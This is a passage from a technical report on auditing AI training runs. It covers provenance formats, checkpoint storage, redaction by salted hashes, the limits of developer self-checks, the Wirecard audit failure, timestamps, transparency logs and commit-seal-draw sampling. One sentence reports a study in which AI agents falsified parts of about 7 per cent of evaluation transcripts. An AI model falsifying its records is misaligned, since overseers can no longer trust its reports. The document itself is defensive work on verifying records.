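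| in-toto with SLSA provenance | Signed statements about how someone built a piece of software | Hashes of inputs and outputs, parameters, start and end times | Events between start and end |
| OpenSSF model signing | Signing all the files of a model together | Which files belong together and who signed them | Any account of training |
| W3C PROV | Describing where any object came from | A graph in which an activity uses some things and generates others | Fields specific to training; a fixed byte form |
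| OpenLineage | Events from data-processing jobs | Runs, their input and output datasets, and whether they finished or failed | Steps, unless the developer adds an extension |
| Croissant | Describing datasets for machine learning | Files with hashes, the structure of the records, licences | The order in which a run read the data |

PROV comes closest in principle. A developer could describe each training step as an activity that used one state and one batch and generated the next state. But the developer would have to invent names for the optimizer state, the data position and everything else needed to repeat a step, so an auditor would still need the developer's documentation.

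SPDX, a Linux Foundation project, has an AI profile that requires little information about training. In version 3.0.1, SPDX's *informationAboutTraining* is a single free-text field. SPDX's *hyperparameter* field records settings chosen before training, such as the learning rate, as name-value pairs. The example's learning rate changes at every step, so a single pair could give only its peak. The conformance rules in SPDX's *AI* concern only licences, so a file with nothing about training can satisfy them. A separate profile for software builds could describe the whole run as one build. SPDX (2026) released a first candidate for version 3.1 in January for testing. It updates the AI and dataset profiles, and a second candidate is to follow, according to *What's new in SPDX 3.1* (Bennet, 2026).

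CycloneDX is a format from the security organisation OWASP, and Ecma International's *CycloneDX Bill of materials specification* (2025) made version 1.7 a formal standard. CycloneDX's *AI models and model cards* describes a text-to-speech model, listing its word error rate, its parent model and a reference to its training data. The dataset's entry gives a web address and the version label "SNAPSHOT" but no hash, although the format allows one, so an auditor who downloaded the dataset later could not tell whether it had changed.

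The official list of property names in CycloneDX's *cdx:ai-ml Namespace Taxonomy* mostly describes a model's structure, such as its number of layers. It has no names for the learning rate, batch size or random seed, so developers have to put them under a placeholder and choose their own names. The list also defines `tune_method`, but the official example below it uses `tuning_method`. A program that follows the list would miss the value in the example, though a person would guess that the two names mean the same thing.

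Governments' expectations for AI inventories are no more detailed. In May, the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published voluntary minimum elements for these inventories, including hashes for models and datasets and the data's origin. The only element covering training is a description of the techniques, which can be a link to a model card.

The sensible course is to keep the step log in a simple, documented format and attach it to a standard file by hash. SLSA provenance has a field for by-products of a build, such as logs, and in-toto lets a developer define its own kind of signed statement. Croissant can describe the datasets. SPDX and CycloneDX files are still useful to customers, whose security tools already read them, but a file's validity is not evidence about the training. Ecma International notes that the CycloneDX standard has no mechanism for enforcing accuracy or completeness,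 and CISA also treats both as needing more than a signature.

CycloneDX 2.0 may be a better format for publishing an audit's results because it is designed to record a supplier's conclusion and an independent auditor's side by side, each with its author and evidence. CycloneDX announced it for autumn 2026, with Ecma's approval expected in December.

### Storage, and how long to keep each file

A full checkpoint for ordinary mixed-precision training takes about 14 bytes per weight. The precise copy of the weights and the optimizer's two running averages take 4 bytes each, and the rounded copy used in the calculations takes 2. For the example model:

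7 × 10⁹ weights × 14 bytes = 98 gigabytes per checkpoint

100 checkpoints × 98 gigabytes = 9.8 terabytes

10,000 step entries × 1 kilobyte = 10 megabytes

The checkpoints are nearly a million times larger than the log. The developer could leave out the rounded copy, which anyone can recompute from the precise one, but that saves only a seventh of the space. Re-running the first 100 steps also requires the starting weights, which add 28 gigabytes unless the code can regenerate them from a seed.

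Every auditor can therefore have the log, the manifest, the run specification and the batch lists, which together would fit on a cheap memory stick. The developer would normally keep the checkpoints and the data (about 160 gigabytes as 4-byte tokens) for inspection, more because of secrecy than size. In the example, transferring 9.8 terabytes over a one-gigabit connection would take only about 22 hours. But for a run as long as Olmo 3's, with about 1.4 million steps, checkpoints of this size every 100 steps would total about 1.4 petabytes and take four months to transfer over the same connection.

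Keeping every checkpoint is expensive relative to training. If storage costs $20 per terabyte per month and a chip costs $2 per hour, storing the 100 checkpoints for a year would cost about $2,350, roughly the same as the 1,170 chip-hours of training. A larger model would not change the ratio, because checkpoint size and the arithmetic between two checkpoints both grow in proportion to the number of weights. Nor would a longer run. The developer can lower the ratio by saving less often or deleting checkpoints later.

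Hashing also takes time, since the state hashes in the step entries cover the same 98 gigabytes at every step. If 64 chips share the work, a step takes about 6.6 seconds, and in that time the machines must hash about 1.5 gigabytes per chip. A developer that finds this too slow could hash the state only at checkpoints, but the auditor could then trace a mismatch only to a block of 100 steps.

A reasonable plan is to keep every checkpoint until the auditor has chosen and finished the tests. After that, the developer could keep only every tenth checkpoint, which takes 980 gigabytes in all, plus the final one if it isn't among them. Checking a step could then require re-running up to 1,000 steps, which takes about 117 chip-hours, instead of up to 100 steps, which takes about 12. The manifest should list the deleted checkpoints.

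The developer should keep the small files for at least as long as anyone uses the model, and longer if someone could still bring legal claims. The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to keep technical documentation, but not checkpoints, for ten years after the system goes on the market. The developer should keep the software environment as long as the checkpoints, because nobody can re-run them without it. Stored files also decay, and a single flipped bit changes a checkpoint's hash just as tampering would, so the developer needs a second copy and should re-hash both from time to time.

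### Redactions that an auditor can check

Blacking out a field in a finished log breaks the hash chain, because the auditor no longer has the bytes that went into the entry's hash. The developer has to prepare for redaction before training starts. For each field that it may want to withhold, the software puts a salted hash in the entry:

d = H([salt, field name, value])

Each field in an entry has its own salt, a random number that stops outsiders from guessing the value. The entry's hash covers d, the field's salted hash, rather than the value itself. If the developer withholds the learning rate at step 4,300, the auditor can still use d to recompute the whole chain. The developer can later disclose the salt and the value, and the auditor can check them against d. SD-JWT, an internet standard for digital credentials, uses the same construction to let people show one detail of a document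 and hide the rest.

The developer needs to store the salts as carefully as the data, because without a field's salt it can no longer prove what the field contained. Each field also needs its own salt. If several fields share one, disclosing it for one field lets an outsider test guesses about the others.

Salting also hides useful connections between entries, because the same dataset name gets a different hash in each one. An auditor could not see that a dataset approved only for research in March was used for the public model in May. A fixed pseudonym for each name, such as "dataset-07", works better. The export can then withhold only the table that links pseudonyms to real names, and include a salted hash of that table.

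The package needs to list every redaction, with its entry and field, the reason for it, who approved it, and how the auditor can see the original. CISA recommends a process for recipients to ask about redacted security information, and it allows them to treat an inventory as incomplete if essential data is missing. The list alone doesn't prove that the developer's reasons are true, since a field marked "trade secret" could hide the name of a file of medical messages. The auditor should therefore choose some redactions, inspect the originals and salts on the developer's premises, and check both the hashes and the stated reasons.

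### Common faults in exports

Honest developers also produce faulty exports, and some of the faults look like tampering. Clocks are a frequent cause. If the machines log local time, an hour repeats when summer time ends, and in the example about 550 steps would appear to overlap with the 550 before them. If two machines' clocks differ, a checkpoint can appear older than the step that produced it. Logging universal time prevents the first problem, and the sequence numbers give the correct order in both cases.

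Tracking tools often thin out measurements to draw charts faster. In Weights & Biases, the usual function for fetching a run's history returns 500 sampled points by default, so an export of the example run would contain about one step in twenty. A one-step spike in the loss would probably be missing. Outsiders can detect this sampling from the regular gaps in the step numbers. Smoothing is harder to detect because every step is present, but a smoothed curve lacks the normal jitter from one batch to the next.

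If two runs share the name "7b-final", the second may overwrite part of the first. The log then contains hashes that match no checkpoint, or its step numbers start again from zero without a recorded restart.

When files don't state their units, values that should agree can differ by a constant ratio. A loss of 2.32 nats per token is the same as 3.35 bits per token, and an auditor who doesn't know which unit the developer used may suspect that someone changed the numbers. A batch size of 1,024 could mean sequences or documents, on one machine or across all of them.

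The worst mistake is to export a dashboard instead of the raw logs. Dashboards round figures and often apply filters set months earlier, such as one that hides crashed runs. They also leave out the hashes, so the auditor can't connect what they show to a checkpoint. An auditor who receives charts or a spreadsheet of chart data should ask for the files the training software wrote.

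## Judging a developer's own integrity check

A well-packaged export often includes a hash-chained log and a script that checks it. The script recomputes the chain from the entries and prints "verified" if the last value matches a reference value in the package. But the developer supplied both the log and the reference value, and they would still match if the developer had changed them together.

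A toy version of the four-entry chain makes this easy to follow. Each entry is a single number, the count of data files that the run read during 100 steps. The first chain value equals the first entry. For each later value, the software multiplies the previous one by 10, adds the new entry and keeps the remainder after dividing by 97:

c₁ = e₁

cₜ = (10cₜ₋₁ + eₜ) mod 97

The run normally read eight files, but between steps 101 and 200 it also read a ninth, which contained private medical messages.

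| Steps | Files in the original log | Original chain | Files in the rewritten log | Rewritten chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| 101–200 | 9 | 89 | 8 | 88 |
| 201–300 | 8 | 25 | 8 | 15 |
| 301–400 | 8 | 64 | 8 | 61 |

If a manager changes the 9 to an 8 but leaves the reference value at 64, the script computes 61 and reports an error. If the manager also changes the reference value to 61, the script prints "verified". SHA-256 would have given no more protection than the toy hash, because the manager did not have to break the hash function. A longer log would not have helped either, since a laptop can rehash the 10 megabytes of step entries from the 7-billion-parameter run in about a second.

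A digital signature does not help either, since the developer can sign 61 as easily as 64. The developer's script could also print "verified" without reading the log. The auditor can test for that by changing one character in a copy of the log and checking that the script fails. Writing a separate checker from the published field definitions is better, and it is a small job. But even a correct checker would compute 61 from the rewritten log and find 61 in the package. The change would be detectable only if an outsider held an earlier copy of the 64.

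### How a bad record passes

Rewriting a finished chain is only one way to get a bad record past the script.

| What went wrong | Example | Why the script passes | What could expose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Somebody altered the entry before hashing | An engineer edits a plain log, and an export tool builds the chain from it two weeks later | The chain starts from the edited text | Chain values that an outsider received during the run |
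| The entry was false from the start | The logger copies the file list from the settings, but the run reads other files | The hash matches the false text | Re-running the step |
| Nobody wrote an entry | The developer fine-tunes the model again with logging switched off | The existing entries still form an unbroken chain | Cluster logs and bills |
| The reference value came from the same source as the log | The manager replaces 64 with 61 | The two values agree | An outsider's earlier copy of the value |

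An outside copy of the final hash would not expose a false entry and would only preserve it. The auditor should also ask when the software computed the hashes. If it hashes each entry as it writes it, nobody has much time to edit the plain text first. If an export tool hashes the log after training, anyone with access to the log could have edited it at any point during the run.

AI agents, as well as people, can introduce false entries. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), which involved staff of the evaluation organisation METR, found that agents had falsified small parts of roughly 7 per cent of the transcripts evaluated. Those transcripts came from evaluations rather than training.

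Xia and colleagues tested false entries in a 100-step fine-tuning run of a 7-billion-parameter model. Before the run, they planned a false loss report at step 19, a false figure for the size of the update at step 35, and a skipped update at step 51. They then hashed and sealed the records as usual. The entry for step 35 gave the size of the update as zero, and the auditor's software rejected it only after re-running the step and getting about 0.085. Separate tests aimed at the other two steps also rejected them. Xia and colleagues state that sealing prevents later edits but does not make the reported values true. A valid hash also does not certify the history before a checkpoint.

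Liu (2026), in *Auditability Is Not One Property*, sets a similar limit on a different kind of check. Liu trained small reinforcement-learning agents on two standard exercises, balancing a pole on a cart and swinging up a two-part pendulum. The software recorded every simulator move and weight update in a hash chain. A verifier then restarted the simulator from the recorded seeds, repeated the recorded moves and checked that the positions and rewards matched exactly. All the recorded runs passed, but Liu explicitly defines a pass as not showing that the logger recorded the training accurately.

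A dishonest developer could easily exploit that exclusion by inventing a series of moves after training, feeding them to the simulator and logging the results. The verifier would get the same results by replaying those moves, even though no agent had made them during training. Liu writes at one point that the replay certifies that the logged trace is the executed trace. That claim goes further than the definition, which is safer to rely on.

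The experiments also show that passing a check on one property implies little about another. Liu extracted simple rules from the behaviour of two pole-balancing agents, and the two sets of rules agreed in all 77 situations that both covered. But when Liu put the agents in 10,000 fresh situations, they chose the same move only 51.4 per cent of the time, about as often as if they had chosen at random between the two possible moves. The logs were intact, but they did not reveal this disagreement.

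An integrity check can also raise a false alarm. In an early version of Liu's ledger, the hash of each update covered a counter and a label that had no effect on training, so two runs with identical updates got different hashes. Liu fixed this by hashing only the fields that affect the update. A developer can reasonably do the same, but the auditor then needs a list of the fields the hash covers, because anyone could change the others without changing the hash.

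### What financial auditors require

Financial auditors have long had to use evidence from the company whose accounts they are checking. *AS 1105*, a standard from the PCAOB, the US regulator of company auditors, treats evidence from a knowledgeable source outside the company as generally more reliable than evidence from inside it, and evidence the auditor obtains directly as more reliable than evidence obtained indirectly. Under the standard, collecting more evidence of the same type cannot make up for poor quality. By the same principle, five scripts that compare the developer's log with the developer's reference value provide little more assurance than one.

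The standard also distinguishes recalculation, which means checking the arithmetic, from reperformance, in which the auditor independently repeats a procedure that the company's staff performed. Running a hash check is recalculation, and re-running a training step is close to reperformance. Auditors may also question the company's staff, but the answers alone are not enough to support a conclusion.

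When auditors use information that a company produced, they have to test its accuracy and completeness, or test the company's controls over both. For a training log, they could test the controls by checking who can edit the logging code, then adding a harmless marked file to a short test run to see whether the log lists it. This takes fewer resources than re-running training steps, but it only works if senior staff cannot switch the controls off for the run being audited.

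A newer rule, which applies to financial years beginning on or after 15 December 2025, covers outside information that reaches the auditor through the company. If the fictional developer rented its chips, it might forward the cloud provider's bill as evidence of the 1,170 chip-hours it claims. The auditor would have to find out how the developer received and stored the bill, then test either whether the developer had modified it or the controls over it. The PCAOB's *Policy Statement Regarding Implementation of Paragraph .10A of AS 1105, Audit Evidence* (2025) lets auditors skip the separate test if they conclude there is no more than a remote possibility that the information was modified in a way that makes it unreliable. An auditor should be slow to conclude this when the bill would settle a disputed figure.

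Asking the cloud provider is simpler. The PCAOB's *AS 2310* sets rules for such requests, which auditors call confirmations. The auditor chooses what to confirm, sends the request directly to the outside party and receives the reply directly. If the reply goes to anyone else, the auditor asks the outside party to send it again. The auditor may not use an intermediary whose safeguards the company can override. The standard also notes that a form with a blank for the outside party to fill in may give more reliable evidence than one that already contains the figure. The auditor would therefore ask how many chip-hours the account used in March, without mentioning 1,170.

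It also matters who controls the address an auditor uses for confirmation. The Italian food company Parmalat, which collapsed in 2003, told its auditors to send a confirmation request to an address that belonged to one of its own lawyers, according to Fortune (2020). An auditor who looks up a reference hash on a website the developer runs is in much the same position.

### The Wirecard case

Wirecard, a German payments company, collapsed in June 2020. DW's *Wirecard's missing billions 'not' in the Philippines* reported that the company had claimed to hold €1.9 billion in trustee accounts in Asia, then announced that the balances probably did not exist.

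The accounting firm EY audited Wirecard for about a decade and came close to discovering its fraud in 2016. The Irish Times' *EY came close to uncovering Wirecard fraud in 2016* (2023), which carries Financial Times reporting, reconstructs the episode from documents and court testimony. EY asked Citadelle, a Singapore firm that supposedly held about €150 million for Wirecard, to confirm the balances. A Citadelle director replied in writing that the firm held no money for Wirecard or its subsidiaries. EY then asked Wirecard to "clarify the matter". Wirecard's head of accounting answered that the reply referred only to "direct cash" and that a second confirmation would surely come. Citadelle sent one to Wirecard the same day, stating that it did hold the money. A Wirecard executive testified that in later years he made fake bank statements and balance confirmations himself, and that Citadelle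 passed them on to EY.

From 2016 to 2018, EY relied on documents and screenshots from the trustee and from Wirecard instead of checking with OCBC, the Singapore bank where the money supposedly was. People with first-hand knowledge told this to the Financial Times, whose report appears in The Irish Times as *EY failed to ask for Wirecard bank statements for three years*. EY has cited Singapore's bank secrecy laws. One of its auditors also maintained that relying on the trustees followed the auditing rules, according to Accounting Today's *Wirecard ‘criminals’ duped us, says EY auditor*. A special investigator for the German parliament found that EY had relied on executives' verbal assurances on key questions in the audits for 2014 to 2016, according to The Irish Times' *EY audit failings on Wirecard laid bare in ‘dynamite’ report*.

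A Singapore court has since sentenced the Citadelle director to 10 years in prison for 13 false confirmation letters covering more than €1.1 billion, and a British businessman to 6.5 years for instigating five of them. Both men said they would appeal, according to the Singapore Police Force's *Two Individuals Convicted And Sentenced For Falsification Of Accounts* (2026). In Munich, the court plans to rule on three former Wirecard managers on 14 January 2027. Rhein-Zeitung's *Wirecard* reports that two of them, including the former head of accounting, deny taking part, but that it is no longer in doubt that the accounts were false.

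Hashing the confirmation letters would not have helped EY, because the letters were false from the start and the hash would have matched on every later check. The letters also looked like outside evidence because they carried another firm's name. An auditor of a training run faces the same risk if the developer pays a contractor to certify the log and the contractor only runs the developer's script. The contractor's signature adds evidence only if the contractor has its own knowledge of the training.

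EY's handling of the 2016 reply is perhaps the more useful warning. When the outside source contradicted the company, EY let the company explain the contradiction away. An auditor who finds a hash mismatch could make a similar mistake by asking the developer for a corrected file and continuing with that one. The auditor should keep the first file, ask what changed and why, and check the explanation against something the developer does not control, such as the cloud provider's records.

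The comparison with finance is limited because usually nobody outside the developer has a separate record of what happened at each training step. A financial auditor can check a customer's stated balance against the bank's own record. A cloud provider may know how long the chips ran, but normally not which documents they processed, and a developer with its own data centre may not use a cloud provider. For many claims, the auditor therefore has to produce the independent evidence by re-running steps or taking measurements.

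### What a self-check is good for

A self-check is still worth having, mainly because most faults in files are accidental. A transfer can break off, a disk can flip a bit, or someone can pack the wrong version of a checkpoint. The script detects all of these before the auditor spends money on harder tests. At two gigabytes per second, hashing the example run's 9.8 terabytes of checkpoints takes about 82 minutes. Computing the hashes during training also added little overhead in the fine-tuning runs of Xia and colleagues.

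The chain also makes later changes riskier for the developer. Once a customer, a regulator and an auditor each have a copy that ends in 64, the developer cannot switch to one ending in 61 without leaving two versions in circulation. To hide the medical file convincingly, the manager would have to alter the batch lists, the token totals and the data manifest as well as the log, and might need help from engineers who could later talk. These obstacles don't stop a determined developer, but they make a quick edit on the day before an audit much less attractive.

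A signed self-check also gives others a definite statement to hold the developer to. Another Wirecard case shows that a signer may be punished for carelessness as well as for forgery. A Singapore court jailed the sole director of a small company for four weeks and barred him from being a director for five years because he had not used reasonable diligence when signing letters to Wirecard (Singapore Police Force, *Director Convicted And Jailed Four Weeks For Failing To Use Reasonable Diligence*, 2024). He was convicted of breaching his duties as a director, whereas liability for a false training record would depend on the local law and the wording of the statement.

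The word "verified" on a screen is a poor basis for liability because it doesn't show who checked the log or what they checked. A better statement would give the final hash of the log, list the runs it covers, and explain when and how the software wrote the entries. A named manager would sign the statement and describe the checks behind it. If the log later turned out to omit a run, the manager could not easily claim that the statement covered only file corruption.

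### A ladder of evidence

The PCAOB's ranking can be adapted to training records. The kinds of evidence below run roughly from weakest to strongest.

| Evidence | What it supports | How a dishonest developer could still mislead the auditor |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's script passes | The files agree with the developer's reference values, if the script works | Supply a script that always passes |
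| The auditor's own checker passes | The files agree with those values | Rewrite the log and the reference values together |
| The log matches a value that an outsider received earlier | Nobody has changed the log since that date | Write false entries before handing over the value |
| A knowledgeable outsider confirms a fact directly to the auditor | That fact, such as the chip-hours used | Collude with the outsider or supply its answers |
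| The auditor re-runs selected steps | Those steps give the recorded results | Leave out whole runs, or falsify steps that the auditor does not test |
| The auditor measures the training independently | What the machines did at that place and time | Train somewhere else |

An auditor could measure the work independently by simply reading an electricity meter that the auditor controls. If each chip and its cooling draw about one kilowatt, the claimed 1,170 chip-hours should use about 1,200 kilowatt-hours. A reading of 3,000 kilowatt-hours would suggest that the machines did far more work than the log records, but it wouldn't show what that work was.

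The order is only a rough guide because the value of each kind of evidence depends on the claim. For the claim about computing power, a usage statement sent directly by the cloud provider may be enough if the developer did not also train elsewhere. That statement is nearly useless for the claim about medical messages, which the auditor would need to test by re-running steps with the listed data and looking for runs that the developer left out. The checks that need little computing should still come first, because a corrupt checkpoint could waste up to 12 chip-hours of re-running.

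## Fixing the record with an outside party before the audit

An outsider who had received the toy log's original chain value, 64, during the run would have caught the manager's rewritten copy, which ended in 61. But an outside copy of the value protects only what the developer wrote before handing it over.

### Commit, seal, then draw the sample

During training, the developer regularly files the latest hash of its log with an outside party. When the run ends, it finalizes the record by filing a commitment to everything, including the released weights. The auditor waits until then to draw a random sample of steps to test. Swapping any two of these stages would give the developer a chance to cheat.

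If the developer seals the record at step 8,000 and commits the last 2,000 steps afterwards, a sample drawn from the sealed record can't include those steps. The developer could therefore train on the private medical messages during them without the sample revealing it.

If the auditor draws the steps to test before the record is sealed, the developer learns which steps they are while it can still choose what the record contains. Because the example run crashed and restarted, its log has two versions of steps 4,201 to 4,260. A developer that knows the auditor will test step 4,230 could present whichever version passes as the one that led to the released model. It could also correct any entry it has not yet committed.

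Drawing the sample before training starts is worse. A sample of ten steps falls in at most ten of the run's 100 blocks between checkpoints. The developer could train the real model on any data, compute the 1,000 steps in those blocks as stated, and invent the entries for the other 9,000.

### Trusted timestamps

The simplest outside party is a service that certifies when a file existed. Haber and Stornetta (1991) wanted to stop a user from back-dating or forward-dating a document even if the service helped. One of their solutions links the hashes from all customers in a single chain, and the service never sees the documents themselves. To back-date a document, the service would have to insert its hash between values that other customers already hold. In *Cryptographically Secure Digital Time-Stamping to Support Trust Management*, Haber and Stornetta note that the scheme's security also depends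 on certain hash values staying reliably available, so somebody has to keep or publish them.

The common internet protocol is simpler but requires more trust. *Internet X.509 Public Key Infrastructure Time-Stamp Protocol (TSP)* (Adams, Cain and colleagues, 2001) describes an authority that receives a hash, adds the time and a serial number, and signs the result. The developer can include a random number in its request, which the authority must return in the signed reply to show that the reply is fresh. An auditor who later hashes the file and gets the same value knows that the file existed by the signed time, provided the authority's clock was right and nobody had stolen its key.

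The authority states how accurate its clock is. Normally, the times on two timestamps show which came first only if they differ by more than the sum of their accuracies. With an accuracy of five seconds, that means more than ten seconds. The example run takes about 6.6 seconds per step on 64 chips, so timestamps alone could not order neighbouring steps, though the hash chain still would.

The authority must also leave the requester's identity out of the timestamp. A developer could therefore get genuine timestamps in March for both versions of the toy log, the one ending in 64 and the one ending in 61, and decide in June which to show. To rule this out, the auditor needs a list of everything the developer submitted for the run.

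### Append-only logs

A public log can provide that list. The best-known example is Certificate Transparency, a system of logs for the certificates that websites use to prove their identity. Domain owners watch the logs for certificates they never requested. Laurie, Messeri and Stradling note in *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* that the same mechanism could log any kind of data. Version 2.0 is formally an experimental protocol. Its Merkle tree is almost the same as the history tree that Crosby and Wallach proposed in 2009.

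The log operator keeps all entries in one growing Merkle tree and signs the root from time to time. An inclusion proof shows that one entry belongs to the tree, using the method described earlier for four entries. It needs at most one hash for each level:

2¹³ = 8,192 < 10,000 ≤ 16,384 = 2¹⁴

14 hashes × 32 bytes = 448 bytes

An auditor can therefore check one of 10,000 step entries against the root with at most 448 bytes of hashes instead of the 10-megabyte log. Including the 60 repeated steps doesn't change this maximum. Some proofs are shorter because 10,000 is not a power of two, which makes the tree uneven. The first entry needs 14 hashes and the last needs 8.

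A consistency proof shows that a newer tree still contains everything in an older one, unchanged and in the same order. Suppose an auditor saved the root after three entries, and the log now has seven. In the notation of the earlier table, with d as the hash that covers entries five to seven, the two roots are

r₃ = H(b₁ ‖ a₃)

r₇ = H(H(b₁ ‖ H(a₃ ‖ a₄)) ‖ d)

The log operator sends a₃, a₄, b₁ and d. The auditor computes both roots from these four values and compares them with the saved root and the new one. If someone had changed the second entry in the meantime, b₁ would have changed too, and no single value of b₁ would give both roots. For a tree of 10,000 entries, a consistency proof needs at most 15 hashes, or 480 bytes.

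These formulas leave out a fixed byte that real logs add to the front of the data before hashing it. The byte is different for entries and for pairs of hashes, so nobody can pass off a pair of hashes as an entry.

### Witnesses

Neither proof stops the operator from keeping two trees. The operator could show the regulator a tree containing 64 and the auditor a tree containing 61, with valid proofs for each. Laurie and colleagues acknowledge that a misbehaving log can get around their checks this way. They conclude that users must treat each log as a trusted third party, and they leave the remedy to other work.

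One remedy is to have independent witnesses sign each root along with the operator. Sigsum, a design for public logs, builds a version of this into the log. A witness stores the last root it signed and signs a new one only after checking a consistency proof between the two. A witness that has signed the tree with 64 would refuse to sign the tree with 61, because no valid proof connects them.

The auditor decides how many signatures are enough. If there are five witnesses and the auditor requires three signatures, two conflicting trees would need six between them, so at least one witness would have to sign both. If the auditor requires four, at least three witnesses would have to sign both. This helps only if the witnesses are independent, since five servers run by the developer's contractors would be no better than one.

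### The SCITT standard

In June 2026, the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets many of the internet's technical standards, published a general design for such registers, known as SCITT. *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains*, by Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, was written with software in mind but allows other uses. An issuer signs a statement and sends it to a transparency service. The service checks the signature, checks the statement against its own admission rules, adds it to an append-only log, and returns a receipt containing signed proof that the statement is in the log. Anyone who trusts the service's key can check the receipt offline. The service must also register its admission rules, so an auditor can see which rules applied on a given day.

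The developer can sign a hash instead of the content, which avoids uploading a 98-gigabyte checkpoint or disclosing a secret data mixture. Each statement names its issuer and its subject. If the subject is the run's identifier, the auditor can ask for every statement about that run and would see any second version of the log registered under that identifier. The developer can also register the same statement with several services and attach all the receipts.

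The architecture requires each service to keep a single history, but the method depends on the log design the service chooses. An auditor should ask whether the service uses witnesses. Birkholz and colleagues also warn that the log may not list statements in the order their issuers signed them. The step log's hash chain is therefore still necessary.

Anyone watching a public register could see when the run started, crashed and ended, which the developer may not intend to reveal. The developer could limit this by registering a hash at fixed times, whether or not the run has progressed, or by using a service open only to the auditor.

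The related standards are incomplete. In late November 2026, the IETF's *Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust (scitt)* listed the specification of the service's programming interface as in the queue for publication. The IETF's steering group was due to consider a receipt format for one type of ledger on 17 December. The page also listed 39 related documents. Many concern records of what AI agents did, but no title mentions model training. For now, a developer would have to agree on a statement format with its auditor.

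### How often to commit

Someone can rewrite an entry unnoticed from the moment the software writes it until an outsider holds a hash that covers it. For the example run on 64 chips, the choices compare as follows.

| When the developer commits | Hashes lodged | Longest time to rewrite an entry |
|---|---|---|
| After every step | 10,060 | About 7 seconds |
| After every checkpoint | About 100 | About 11 minutes |
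| Only at the end | 1 | About 18 hours |

These times assume that the developer lodges each hash immediately. If the developer of a large model committed only at the end of the run, it would have much longer to rewrite the earliest entries, about 47 days for a run as long as Olmo 3 32B's.

Committing the record only at the end of a run gives people time to notice a problem, discuss it and agree on a cover-up. Committing every eleven minutes prevents most of that. Shortening the interval to seven seconds helps less, because the remaining threat is a program that writes false entries automatically and can do so before any deadline. For most runs, committing at every checkpoint is enough.

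When the example run crashed after step 4,260, the latest outside hash covered step 4,200. The developer could have deleted the 60 abandoned entries before the next commitment, leaving a chain with no trace of the crash. It should therefore lodge a hash with the outside party before every restart. If it can't reach that party, it should record and explain the gap.

The arrival times are also evidence. If a developer says two hashes are 100 steps apart but they arrive one minute apart, 64 chips cannot have done those steps in that time. A dishonest developer could pass this check by preparing the hashes in advance and releasing them at a believable pace.

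### The seal and the random beacon

ReplayAudit, the system for checking outsourced fine-tuning, has the most detailed published version of this sequence. In the reference protocol of Xia and colleagues, the client and the provider fix the specification, the dataset and the sampling rule before training, and the provider commits to each step as it goes. Each commitment is a hash of the step's record with a random salt. In their tests with a 7-billion-parameter model, a commitment took 0.079 milliseconds, so 10,000 would take less than a second. After the last step, the provider hands over a seal with these contents.

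| In the seal | What the provider could otherwise do |
|---|---|
| Fingerprint of the specification | Claim later that it had agreed to other settings |
| Merkle root of the dataset | Swap in different documents |
| Commitment to the base model's weights | Start from a cheaper model |
| Number of steps and checkpoint interval | Drop the last steps, or claim that a checkpoint was never due |
| Last value of the hash chain, and a Merkle root over all step commitments | Change, reorder or remove entries |
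| Sampling rule and sample size | Argue for an easier test |
| Name of the random beacon and the rule for choosing a round | Pick a convenient random number |
| Hash of the final weights | Deliver a different model |
| Time of the seal | Claim that it sealed before the draw when it did not |

The auditor checks the chain, acknowledges the seal and fixes its time. The random sample then comes from drand, a public beacon that publishes a new random value at regular intervals. A group of organisations produces each value jointly, so nobody can predict it unless enough of them collude. The auditor takes the first value published after the seal, b, and computes

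seed = H(b ‖ c)

where c is the last value of the hash chain. The seed determines the sample, so anyone with the sealed record can repeat the draw and confirm that the auditor did not choose easy steps as a favour to the developer.

Xia and colleagues require that the provider be unable to choose among several seals or beacon rounds after seeing the random values. The value c depends on the salt in the last entry, so changing only that salt gives a new seal and a completely different sample. A provider that could replace its seal after seeing b could keep trying new salts until one gave a sample that missed the false steps. Even if only one sample in a thousand missed them, this would take about a thousand attempts on average, which is little work for a computer. The auditor should therefore accept only one seal per run, and an outside timestamp or log receipt should establish when it arrived.

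When Xia and colleagues tested a prototype on a 7-billion-parameter model, they drew the sample from local randomness after sealing instead of using the beacon. The salts were public, and no independent party certified the time of the seal, so an outsider would have to trust the researchers about the order of events. A separate 20-step test with a tiny two-layer model did use a drand value to choose the sample. The provider in that test had sealed a fabricated update at step 7. The draw selected steps 6, 7 and 13, and the checker accepted 6 and 13 and rejected 7.

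A beacon is also useful during training. A timestamp gives the latest time an entry could have been written, and copying the newest beacon value into the entry gives the earliest. The training itself could still be older than the entry. To rule that out, the developer could use the beacon value to shuffle the next block of data, since nobody could have computed the training steps on the shuffled data before the value existed.

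### Committing one epoch at a time

ReplayAudit ranks all steps by their reported losses and update sizes before drawing the sample, so the provider has to keep every checkpoint until the run ends. *SciCheck* describes a way to delete most of them earlier. At the end of each epoch, the developer posts the Merkle root of that epoch's checkpoints on a shared ledger. A random value that appears only afterwards, such as the hash of the ledger's next block, determines which segments the auditor will test. The developer keeps the checkpoints needed for those segments and deletes the rest.

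In experiments with three small models, this would have cut storage by a factor of 5 to 17 compared with keeping every checkpoint. At about 300,000 parameters, peak storage fell from 2,312 to 140 megabytes for one model and from 292 to 60 megabytes for another.

The storage saving comes from drawing part of the sample before the run is over, which weakens the order of commit, seal and draw. If the auditor will test only ten segments, and all ten have been drawn by the middle of the run, the developer knows that nobody will check the rest. *SciCheck* acknowledges that the developer could then fabricate the second half without risk. The proposed fix is to select each segment independently with the same probability, so that the developer can't learn anything about later draws from earlier ones.

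For the 7-billion-parameter run, the scheme could work in groups of ten checkpoints, since pretraining makes only about one pass through the data. The developer would store one group (980 gigabytes) plus the selected checkpoints. If each checkpoint has a one-in-ten chance of selection, the selected ones would take up another 980 gigabytes on average by the end of the run. The total, about 2 terabytes, is a fifth of the 9.8 terabytes needed to keep every checkpoint. But if investigators had a new question after an accident a year later, they could re-run training only from the checkpoints that happened to be selected.

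Another gap, which the developer can easily close, is that the committed segments need not form one continuous run ending in the submitted model, so a developer could commit one run and deliver the model from another. *SciCheck* suggests checking that each segment's final weights match the next segment's starting weights, and that the last segment's final weights match the delivered model. The auditor needs only the hashes for this.

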